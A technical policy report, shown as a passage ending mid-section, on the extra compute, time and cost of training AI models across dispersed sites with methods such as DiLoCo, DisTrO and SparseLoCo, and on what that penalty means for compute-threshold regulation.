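# The extra cost of low-communication AI training, and which actors can afford it

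## What is being compared when a training run is spread across many sites?

Low-communication training is a group of methods for training one AI model on computers that are far apart. Developers normally train a large model on thousands of specialised chips in a single facility, because the chips have to exchange very large amounts of data every few seconds, which is easiest over short, very fast cables. Chips connected this way form a colocated cluster. A dispersed run does the same job at several sites connected by slower long-distance links. Methods such as DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, and DisTrO, from the start-up Nous Research, make this practical but lose some efficiency. The loss can mean more computation, more calendar time or more money, and these three increases need not be the same size.

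### A training step and its traffic

A language model is a list of numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion of them. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts every next token (a word or a piece of one). The chips compare these predictions with the actual text and use the errors to calculate a gradient. The gradient has one number for each weight, giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the errors. The chips adjust the weights slightly in that direction, then start the next batch. Each addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP, and the total for the whole run is called its training compute.

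Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide each batch among many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas then exchange gradients, average them, and all apply the same update.

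With equal shares, that average is the gradient of the whole batch, so the result matches what a single, large enough chip would have produced. This holds only if every replica starts each step from identical weights. A replica that skipped an exchange would calculate its next gradient from weights the others no longer had, and the copies would drift apart. So in the ordinary method, the replicas exchange gradients after every batch, and none can continue until the exchange is finished.

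The time this wastes depends on the link. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to compute. If the exchange adds 1 second, the chips are idle 20% of the time. If it runs over the public internet and takes 60 seconds, they compute for 4 of every 64 seconds, a utilisation of 6.25%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a more extreme case in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). It estimates how long a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take to train by the ordinary method over home internet connections, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. Each update requires sending 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receiving as many back, roughly 4.3 × 10^13 bits in all. At 60 megabits per second, that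 takes about 8 days, so all 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

That figure covers only data transfer, not computing time. To finish the same exchange in ten seconds, a link would have to carry about 4.3 terabits per second, some 70,000 times the speed of the home connection (own calculation: 4.3 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10 seconds, then ÷ 60 megabits per second). Nobody proposes to train a model this way, and a home computer could not hold DeepSeek-V3, but the calculation shows why a dispersed run over the internet has to exchange data less often or send less each time.

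Distance also adds delay that more bandwidth does not remove. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and that signals in optical fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light.

### Three settings that share a name

People use "decentralised training" for arrangements with little in common beyond the distance between the chips.

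One setting is a few very large sites connected by dedicated fibre. Developers split runs this way because it is hard to obtain enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run split into ten one-gigawatt blocks. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances. The links between such sites have far more capacity than home internet. Companies can lease "dark fibre", which is unused cable already in the ground, or pay for new lines. Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer.

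Another arrangement is many small sites on ordinary internet connections. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, on machines on different continents that communicated at typical internet speeds. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a similar run for a model of 72 billion weights. Anyone could join without approval, and participants earned rewards for the computing they contributed.

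A training run can also use volunteers' own machines. The best-known precedent, from outside AI, is Folding@home, a protein-simulation project that had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Consumer machines upload slowly, join and leave during a run, and have little memory. A replica has to fit on the machine that trains it, so memory limits the model's size unless developers split the model into pieces and give each machine one. Pluralis Research, another start-up, did this to train a model of 7.5 billion weights on a volunteer network.

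Kryś and colleagues propose separating *distributed* training, which uses physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating body, from *decentralised* training, which uses chips contributed by a community with no central coordinator. The distinction is useful for policy because a regulator can contact a coordinating body. The size of the penalty, however, depends on the links, the number of sites and what each site can hold. A single company that joined forty small sites over the internet would be doing distributed training, but it would face much the same engineering problem as Prime Intellect. By the paper's own account, no training system had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, so its main example, INTELLECT-1, fits the definition only loosely. The term "dispersed run" covers all of these cases.

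### Three multipliers

The penalty of a dispersed run is a ratio, and the colocated cluster is always the thing underneath the line.

- The **compute multiplier** is the number of operations a dispersed run needs, divided by the number a colocated run needs for the same model quality.
- The **time multiplier** is the calendar time of the dispersed run, divided by that of a colocated run on the same chips.
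- The **cost multiplier** is the money the dispersed run needs, divided by what a colocated run needs for the same model quality.

Researchers usually judge "the same quality" by the model's prediction error on text it has not seen, or by its scores on standard tests.

Four losses contribute to these ratios. The most discussed is that each operation may improve the model less. When replicas train separately for a while, or send only approximate gradients, the combined update is worse than the one a colocated cluster would have made, so the run needs more operations to reach the same point. This raises the compute multiplier, and the run also takes more time and money.

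Idle time is a separate loss. A chip that is waiting for data performs no operations, so waiting lengthens the run without raising the compute multiplier. Ordinary data parallelism over the internet does exactly the same mathematics as a colocated run, so its compute multiplier is 1. But in Kryś and colleagues' illustration, each step takes 64 seconds, compared with 5 over the faster link, which is a time multiplier of 12.8 (own calculation). Low-communication methods accept some increase in the compute multiplier to eliminate most of the waiting.

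A dispersed run can also produce a model that is too small for the compute used to train it. For any amount of training compute, there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of data. Small sites and slow links push a developer towards fewer weights. Epoch AI calculates that with ordinary methods at 60 megabits per second, the largest model whose replicas could synchronise in under ten minutes has about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. A developer with a lot of compute and a small model has to train it on more data than is best, which is called over-training, and each further operation improves the model less. Many developers over-train on purpose because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, so this may not be a loss for them.

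What remains is overhead: network links, staff, storage and spare equipment at each extra site. It shows up mainly in the cost multiplier.

An invented example shows how the ratios can differ. Suppose a colocated run takes 100 days on 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, and the chips spend 90% of the time computing. The dispersed run uses the same chips at several sites, needs 20% more operations for an equally good model, and keeps the chips computing only 75% of the time. The extra sites cost half a million dollars. The last column changes only the rent for chips at scattered sites, to $1.50 an hour, which small operators with spare capacity might charge.

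| | Colocated | Dispersed | Dispersed, cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (colocated = 1) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Utilisation | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Days on 1,000 chips | 100 | 144 | 144 |
| Chip rental | $4.80M | $6.91M | $5.18M |
| Extra sites | none | $0.50M | $0.50M |
| Total cost | $4.80M | $7.41M | $5.68M |

All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones (own calculation). The time multiplier is the compute multiplier times the ratio of the two utilisations, or 1.20 × (90 ÷ 75) = 1.44. The cost multiplier is the ratio of the two total costs, 7.41 ÷ 4.80 = 1.54, or 1.18 with the cheaper chips. The same run therefore uses 20% more compute, takes 44% longer and costs between 18% and 54% more, so a quoted "penalty" is ambiguous unless it specifies which ratio is meant.

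The time multiplier holds the number of chips fixed because adding chips to finish sooner would mean comparing a larger cluster with a smaller one. The baseline, a colocated run, is hypothetical for a company that cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place or a volunteer group that could never afford a cluster. Their real alternative to accepting the penalty is to train a smaller model or none.

### Why the number matters to policy

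Several laws and proposals identify powerful models by their training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the main reason: a model's abilities become known only after training, while a developer can estimate the number of operations beforehand and outsiders can check it by monitoring chips. The institute, a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, acknowledges that compute tracks ability only roughly. A compute threshold applies wherever the chips are, but compliance is easier to check when they are in a few very large buildings. Epoch AI concludes that dispersed training limits the reach of any rule whose enforcement relies on large data centres. How serious that limit is depends on the penalty for dispersing the training. If the multipliers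 are close to 1, lacking a large cluster is only a small disadvantage. If they are 5 or 10, dispersed training is an option mainly for actors who could have afforded a large cluster anyway.

Some specialists think the worry is overdone. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so there are few companies to watch. This argument is good for large sites on dedicated fibre but weaker for chips pooled by many small owners, because it is unclear how much compute they could gather and how much of it they would lose to the penalty.

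The European Union's AI Act has the lower compute threshold of the two laws at issue here. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can also put a model in that class by its own decision, and it can change the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July text. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million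 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the AGORA database of AI legislation, 2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which no small collective would have. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. A draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws and so could leave SB 53 without force, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

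The lowest figure comes from a proposal with no legal standing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They say the political will for it does not exist. The institute estimates that a run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the treaty's limit but below both laws' thresholds.

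These thresholds count wasted operations as well as useful ones. With the invented compute multiplier of 1.2, a dispersed run that stopped at 10^25 FLOP would yield a model only as good as one from a colocated run of 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP (own calculation: 10^25 ÷ 1.2). The operation count alone therefore puts a developer who disperses a run at a slight disadvantage. But the treaty would also confine any concentration of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to monitored facilities. That provision depends much more directly on the assumption that a large run needs a large cluster.

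## How do DiLoCo, DisTrO and related methods reduce communication?

Ordinary data parallelism sends a full-size gradient after every batch. DiLoCo synchronises far less often, while DisTrO sends far less data each time. Some newer methods do both. All of these methods require each site to hold the whole model. If a site can't, developers have to split the model between sites and compress the data passed between the parts.

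### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a variant of federated averaging, a technique for training a shared model on many phones without collecting their owners' data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights, θ. With M sites there are M replicas.
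2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's step using running averages of that weight's recent gradients.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved. If replica m ends with weights θₘ, its change is gₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange their changes and average them: g = (1/M) × Σ gₘ. This average is the outer gradient, which some papers call a pseudo-gradient.
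5. An outer optimiser uses g to update the shared weights. Every site receives the result, and the next round begins.

The simplest outer optimiser would subtract g from θ, which gives the plain average of the replicas' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that federated averaging of this kind performed poorly. They used Nesterov momentum instead, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

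- v ← βv + g
- θ ← θ − α(g + βv)

Here v starts at zero and accumulates past outer gradients. The momentum β, set to 0.9, controls how much of v carries over to the next round. The outer learning rate α, set to 0.7, scales the whole update.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their changes are 0.10 and 0.06, so g is 0.08. In the first round v is also 0.08, and the shared weight becomes 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.894 (own calculation), which is slightly further from 1.00 than either replica's value. Later rounds will move the weight further still if the replicas' changes stay in the same direction, but changes that keep reversing will largely cancel out.

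The drawback of training replicas separately is that they diverge, and a larger H gives them more time to do so. Averaging them therefore doesn't produce the same model as one continuous run on all the data.

### How much traffic H saves

The table assumes a model with 10 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens in batches of 4 million, which takes 50,000 steps. At 32 bits per weight, a full set of weight changes is 40 GB. Each site uploads one full set at each synchronisation, over either the 60-megabit home connection in Epoch AI's example or a 1-gigabit line.

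| H | Synchronisations | Sent by each site | Upload time at 60 Mb/s | Upload time at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2,000 TB | 8.5 years | 185 days |
| 30 | 1,667 | 67 TB | 103 days | 6.2 days |
| 500 | 100 | 4 TB | 6.2 days | 8.9 hours |

All the figures are this report's own calculations. Dividing 50,000 by H gives the number of synchronisations, multiplying that by 40 GB gives the total upload, and dividing the total by the link speed gives the upload time. The row for H = 1 has the same traffic as ordinary data parallelism. The figures exclude downloads and computing time.

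Raising H makes synchronisations less frequent, but each one still transfers 40 GB. That takes 89 minutes at 60 megabits per second, and in the original version of DiLoCo the chips sit idle until the transfer finishes.

### The 2023 experiment

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then gave copies to eight workers (their word for sites), which each took another 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500. They compared the result with three other ways of continuing from the same starting point. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

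| How training continued | Compute | Time | Traffic (DiLoCo = 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, synchronising every step | 8× | 1× | 500 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

With the same compute and 500 times less traffic, DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary training with batches eight times larger. That baseline was weak because very large batches use data inefficiently. Ordinary training with normal-sized batches and eight times as many steps used the same compute and produced a better model than either. Douillard and colleagues list this among DiLoCo's limitations and attribute it to the outer update, which in effect uses too large a batch.

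The method still worked well with long gaps between synchronizations and with bad connections. Going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly losing half of the outer gradients raised it by at most 2.1%. Increasing the number of workers from 16 to 64 used four times as much compute but did not improve perplexity, which was 14.91 with 16 workers and 14.96 with 64. The largest model tested had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Google's later study of how the results change with scale, is discussed with the evidence on the compute multiplier.

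### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to reduce the large bursts of data and the waiting.

Streaming DiLoCo's first change was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronise one fragment at a time. Each fragment still goes H steps between synchronisations, but different fragments synchronise at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, one might synchronise at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic stays the same, but the largest single transfer shrinks, by a factor of eight for the paper's 24-layer model.

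Next, they let the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, each replica blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. This removes most of the waiting, but the update is slightly out of date by the time it takes effect. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, delays of up to ten inner steps raised the loss, another measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2%. They recommend a maximum of five steps because longer delays improve utilisation little further.

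Finally, each site sends its changes in 4 bits per number instead of 32, using one bit for the sign and three for the size. The receiving sites add up the numbers at full 32-bit precision. This caused no loss of quality in tests, even for a model with a billion weights.

Streaming DiLoCo compares its method, with all three changes and H = 100, against ordinary data parallelism on a model of 1 billion weights, using two replicas. After 250 billion tokens, both methods had reached a loss of 2.45. The ordinary run had exchanged 4,418 terabytes and the Streaming DiLoCo run 11, which is 400 times less. Synchronising every 100 steps accounts for a factor of 100, and the smaller numbers account for the remaining factor of 4 (own calculation). Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of the three standard tests and about two points lower on the third, a set of easy science questions. Two replicas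 is the easiest case for DiLoCo, since only two copies of the model can drift apart.

DiLoCo also needs more memory. Training with AdamW stores three numbers for every weight: the weight itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared value of the weight and the outer momentum, for a total of five, about two-thirds more. Streaming DiLoCo needs the extra numbers for only one fragment at a time, so a site can keep the rest in ordinary computer memory. The Streaming DiLoCo paper estimates that, for a model of 100 billion weights, this reduces the extra load on the chips' own memory to 2%.

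The three changes may depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the overlap on its own, without fragments, in a model of 1.5 billion weights. The researchers checked the details with the Streaming DiLoCo team, which had not released its code. Training still broke down, after about 900 steps at H = 100 and about 500 steps with the original paper's settings. They concluded that synchronising in fragments is crucial for stable training when updates arrive late.

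### Quantisation, sparsification and error feedback

Quantisation means sending numbers in fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 different values and two bits only 4, so the sender rounds each number to the nearest value available. This rounding does little harm until very few bits are left. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 2.70 with 32, 3 or 2 bits per number, but 4.79 with 1 bit. The system tested also used error feedback, which helps to compensate for the rounding.

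Quantisation alone can reduce traffic at most 32-fold, from 32 bits per number to one. Sparsification can reduce it further by sending only some of the numbers. Usually the sender picks the largest entries ("top-k" selection) and transmits each with its position in the list. This loses more information than quantisation, because the sender drops most entries instead of rounding them. Streaming DiLoCo reports significantly worse results with sparsification than with 4-bit numbers.

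Error feedback is the standard fix. The sender keeps a running total of the changes it has not sent and adds it to the next round's changes. In the invented example below, a model has four weights and a site may send only one entry per round.

| Round | New change | With the amount kept back | Sent | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, −5, 3, 1 | 8, −5, 3, 1 | 8 (first weight) | 0, −5, 3, 1 |
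| 2 | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, −7, 6, 2 | −7 (second weight) | 4, 0, 6, 2 |
| 3 | 3, −1, 2, 1 | 7, −1, 8, 3 | 8 (third weight) | 7, −1, 0, 3 |

Without error feedback, the site would have sent 8, then 4, then 3, all for the first weight, and the other three weights would never have moved. With it, the site sends at least part of the change for three of the four weights, and the last column holds exactly what remains unsent (own calculation). No change is lost, though much of it arrives late. Practical systems usually shrink the record of unsent changes a little each round so that very old changes fade away.

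Another drawback of sparsification is that downloads grow with the number of sites, even though each site's upload stays small. Each site sends only its own largest entries, and these differ between sites, so the combined update has many more entries than any one site sent.

### DeMo and DisTrO

Nous Research built its methods on sparsification. DeMo, short for "decoupled momentum optimisation", synchronises after every step, as ordinary training does, but sends only a tiny part of the usual data. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe each step as follows:

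1. Each worker calculates a gradient from its own data and adds it to its momentum, a running sum of recent gradients. It does not share either of them in full.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG image compression. This rewrites each block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns.
3. It sends the k strongest patterns in each block, where k is typically between 1 and 32, and subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum.
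4. All workers combine the patterns they receive, convert them back and apply the same update to their weights.

Each worker subtracts from its momentum only what it sends, so anything unsent stays there and builds up. The momentum therefore also serves as the error-feedback record, which needs no extra memory. The transform matters because each pattern spreads over a whole block, so even a few patterns adjust many weights at once.

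The main difference from DiLoCo is that DeMo's replicas hold identical weights at every step and differ only in their momentum, so they do not drift apart as DiLoCo's do. However, they update without a complete, up-to-date gradient. They also need a connection at every step, so a delay of a tenth of a second can hold up every step, whereas it affects DiLoCo only once every 500 steps.

Peng and colleagues trained models of 300 million and 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100 chips. For the smaller model, with k = 8, each chip sent 7.5 MB per step instead of 637 MB, or 85 times less. For the larger one, with k = 16, each chip sent 55 MB instead of 2,417 MB, or 44 times less. On three standard tests, the models matched or outscored models trained the ordinary way with AdamW.

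In that comparison, the researchers used recommended settings for AdamW and did not fully tune them because of the expense. In a shorter experiment on the smaller model they tuned AdamW thoroughly, and DeMo then did worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence". They also acknowledge the growth in downloads. With eight workers and k = 32, uploads fell 128-fold but downloads only 16-fold. They intend DeMo mainly for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large worker.

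DisTrO ("distributed training over the internet") is a family of optimisers that developed from DeMo, although Nous announced DisTrO first. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, August 2024) compared it with ordinary training on a model of 1.2 billion weights. Both runs used 32 H100s and 105 billion tokens. DisTrO finished with a lower loss, 2.373 against 2.449, but took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. With DisTrO, each chip received 86.8 MB per step instead of 74.4 GB, an 857-fold reduction.

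The figure of 857 overstates how much DisTrO reduces downloads. It is based on each chip receiving a full copy of the gradient from each of the other 31, or 74.4 GB in total (own calculation: 1.2 billion × 2 bytes × 31). In ordinary training, a server or the chips themselves can add up the gradients on the way and deliver a single average, which is 2.4 GB at 16 bits per number. DisTrO's downloads are 28 times smaller than that. Its uploads are 857 times smaller, at 2.8 MB instead of 2.4 GB (own calculation).

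Nous's claims about DisTrO have very different kinds of support:

- The DeMo paper gives a full algorithm, with code, and tests it on up to 1 billion weights. Nous calls DeMo the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO" in a project file copied on Ecosyste.ms, and says in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* that DisTrO improved on it further. DeMo's results are therefore good evidence for the general approach but do not describe DisTrO exactly.
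- The 857-fold reduction comes from a preliminary report with measurements but no description of the method. The authors wrote that they did not yet fully understand why it worked.
- The same report asserts reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times in pretraining (the main stage, in which a model learns from general text) and up to 10,000 times in later fine-tuning. It cites preliminary tests but gives no data from them. Its summary promises "four to five orders of magnitude", although 857 is slightly less than three.
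- The figure of 10,000 for pretraining, in VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*, goes beyond the report, which gives that number only for fine-tuning.
- Nous announced a training run for a 15-billion-weight model on 2 December 2024, the same day it released the DeMo paper. The paper does not cover that run.

### SparseLoCo

Synchronising rarely and sending little each time should together save more than either does alone. Sarfi and colleagues tried the obvious combination, running DiLoCo but sending only the largest entries of each site's weight change, with and without error feedback. Model quality fell sharply when they sent only a small share of the entries. They suspect that outer momentum is the cause, because it keeps pushing the few weights that a site reported and so lets them dominate later updates.

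Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum and relies on error feedback to do its work. After H inner steps, replica m has a change gₘ, as in DiLoCo, and a record eₘ of what it has not yet sent. It then does the following:

- eₘ ← βeₘ + gₘ
- sₘ = the largest entries of eₘ, rounded to 2 bits each
- eₘ ← eₘ − sₘ

The sites exchange and average the messages sₘ, multiply the average by a learning rate and subtract the result from the shared weights. The factor β, normally 0.95, gradually shrinks old entries. Apart from the subtraction in the last line, eₘ accumulates past changes as v does in DiLoCo.

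To check whether error feedback can replace outer momentum, the researchers first removed the outer momentum from DiLoCo, which raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. They then gave each replica its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest quarter of the momentum entries. The loss was 2.761, almost the same as with the original method, so the part of the momentum that error feedback removes is evidently not needed.

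The main experiment tests several methods on the same 512-million-weight model, with eight replicas and 10 billion training tokens. The percentages are the shares of entries that a replica sends each time it communicates.

| Method | Size of each message | Synchronisations | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
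| DeMo, 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

The totals are this report's own calculations (message size × number of synchronisations) and exclude the extra downloads that sparse methods cause. By this measure, the better SparseLoCo run cut traffic by a factor of about 890 and almost matched ordinary training. Each entry it sent took about 8.6 bits, of which 2 held the value and the rest gave the entry's position (own calculation: 17.2 MB ÷ 3.12% of 512 million entries).

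This ranking comes from SparseLoCo's four inventors, two of whom are at the company Covenant AI. DeMo's inventors had compared their method with DiLoCo on a smaller model, also with eight workers, and found DeMo better. Each team presumably knew best how to tune its own method. The workers in the SparseLoCo comparison also communicated every 15 steps (H = 15), far more often than the every 500 steps of the original DiLoCo experiment. When Sarfi and colleagues raised H to 50, SparseLoCo's best loss rose to 2.78 and DiLoCo's to 2.81. In a larger test, with 2 billion weights, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training. The *Covenant-72B* team used SparseLoCo for its much larger run over the internet.

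### Splitting the model between sites

All these methods need a full replica of the model at every site, however little they send. A DiLoCo replica of a 10-billion-weight model stores five 32-bit numbers per weight, or 200 GB, before it processes any text. At that rate, a graphics card with 24 GB could hold a model of about 1.2 billion weights (24 GB ÷ 20 bytes per weight, own calculation). *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains that the usual way of dividing a larger model inside a cluster requires constant exchanges between all the chips that share a layer, over connections approaching a terabyte per second.

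Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, so one site can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each site passes its results, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, error signals travel back through the sites in reverse order.

These transfers cannot wait for 500 steps, because each site needs the previous site's output before it can start. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers per token at 16 bits each, a batch of 4 million tokens sends about 33 GB across every boundary, and as much again on the way back (own calculation: 4 million × 4,096 × 2 bytes). That is close to the 40 GB that ordinary data parallelism would send for a 10-billion-weight model. Splitting the model therefore solves the memory problem but brings back the frequent, large transfers that DiLoCo had removed.

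*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, designed for cheap, unreliable machines. It assigns several machines to each pipeline stage, all holding the same layers. Each machine can send its results to any machine in the next stage, and sends more to the faster ones. If a machine goes offline, another takes over its work. Every few minutes, the system reassigns machines from underused stages to overloaded ones.

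The test used 400 low-powered T4 chips that the cloud provider could withdraw at any time, with network speeds below 200 megabits per second and 8-bit activations. The baseline was ordinary data parallelism on 128 much faster A100s. Over about four weeks, the two runs learned in a similar way. But the model was unusual because it reused each set of weights in 16 successive layers, so it had only 1 billion weights but required as much computing as a model of 13 billion. The chips therefore had more work to do between transfers, and the system ran at 92% of the speed it would have reached with a perfect network. With ordinary layers it ran at 46% (own calculation from the reported throughputs).

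Compressing activations further is difficult because an error in an activation compounds as it passes through every later layer, while a rounding error in a gradient affects only one update. In *A Third Path*, Pluralis called splitting a model over slow links an unsolved research problem. It published its answer, Protocol Models, in 2025.

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, first confirmed that the usual techniques fail at 100-fold compression of activations. The model would not train with either top-k selection or a low-rank approximation, and quantisation could not compress that far. They then made the activations easier to compress by restricting the matrices that write each layer's output to 40 directions instead of 4,096. Forty numbers can then describe what the layers have added for each token. The rest of the activation depends only on the token and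 its position, so each site can look it up in a table it already has. The next site can therefore rebuild the activation exactly from about a hundredth of the data.

The compressed model, with 2 billion weights split over eight chips on 80-megabit links, processed 592 tokens per second. The same chips processed 603 on 100-gigabit links and only 36 on the slow links without compression. The team also trained a model of 8 billion weights on 64 chips in four regions, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It trained about as fast as a version on fast links in a single region, while an uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

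These figures are better evidence about speed than about quality, because the 2-billion-weight models trained for only 12 hours. At 592 tokens per second, that is about 26 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 40 billion that would suit a model of that size (own calculation at 20 tokens per weight). A better test of quality trained a 640-million-weight model on a full 12 billion tokens. The compressed model reached a perplexity of 12.53, slightly better than the uncompressed model's 12.61. The Protocol Models method limits how the model can be designed, and it is not known whether 40 directions would be enough for a much larger model.

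Developers can split a model and still synchronise infrequently. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes dividing replicas into stages and using SparseLoCo to synchronise each stage separately.

### Do larger models suffer less from slow links?

Ryabinin and colleagues argue that chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data as layers get larger, because computing grows faster than traffic. They call this the square-cube law. In their simplified model, a layer multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ operations but produces only n² numbers to send. Doubling n therefore multiplies the computing by eight and the traffic by four.

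In an experiment with one layer per server and 500-megabit links, chips were busy 18% of the time with the narrow layers of a small 2018 language model, 32% with layers 4,096 numbers wide and 82% with layers as wide as those of GPT-3, at 12,288. A delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, cut these figures to 3%, 15% and 60%. Chips are busier when layers are wider or each site holds more of them, so a developer who makes a model larger by adding both layers and sites gains nothing. Chips faster than the V100s in this experiment, which date from 2017, would be busy less of the time because they finish sooner and wait longer.

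The Streaming DiLoCo paper applies the same law to its method. In its simulation, a dispersed run using this method needs a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95% of the time, whether the model has 1 billion weights or 100 billion. Ordinary data parallelism needs 100 gigabits per second for the smallest model and 300 for the largest.

The argument is weaker for DiLoCo, because the data to send and the computing needed for each token both grow in proportion to the number of weights, so the ratio between them stays the same. Larger models gain only if each step takes longer, as it does in the simulation, which gives a transfer more time to finish in the background. A developer who adds chips at every site to keep the steps short would also need faster links.

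## How much extra compute is needed to reach the same model quality?

Researchers rarely measure the compute multiplier directly. They usually train two identical models on the same amount of data, one in the ordinary way and one with DiLoCo, so both runs perform the same number of operations. They then compare the final losses, which typically differ by a percent or two. Converting that difference into a compute multiplier requires working out how much less compute an ordinary run would have needed to reach the DiLoCo run's loss.

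### Google's measurements

The results most often used to estimate this extra compute come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, which Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google published in March 2025. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas that synchronised every 30 steps (H = 30). The training budget was 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best balance between model size and training data for a fixed amount of compute. For every combination they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result, so both methods were well tuned.

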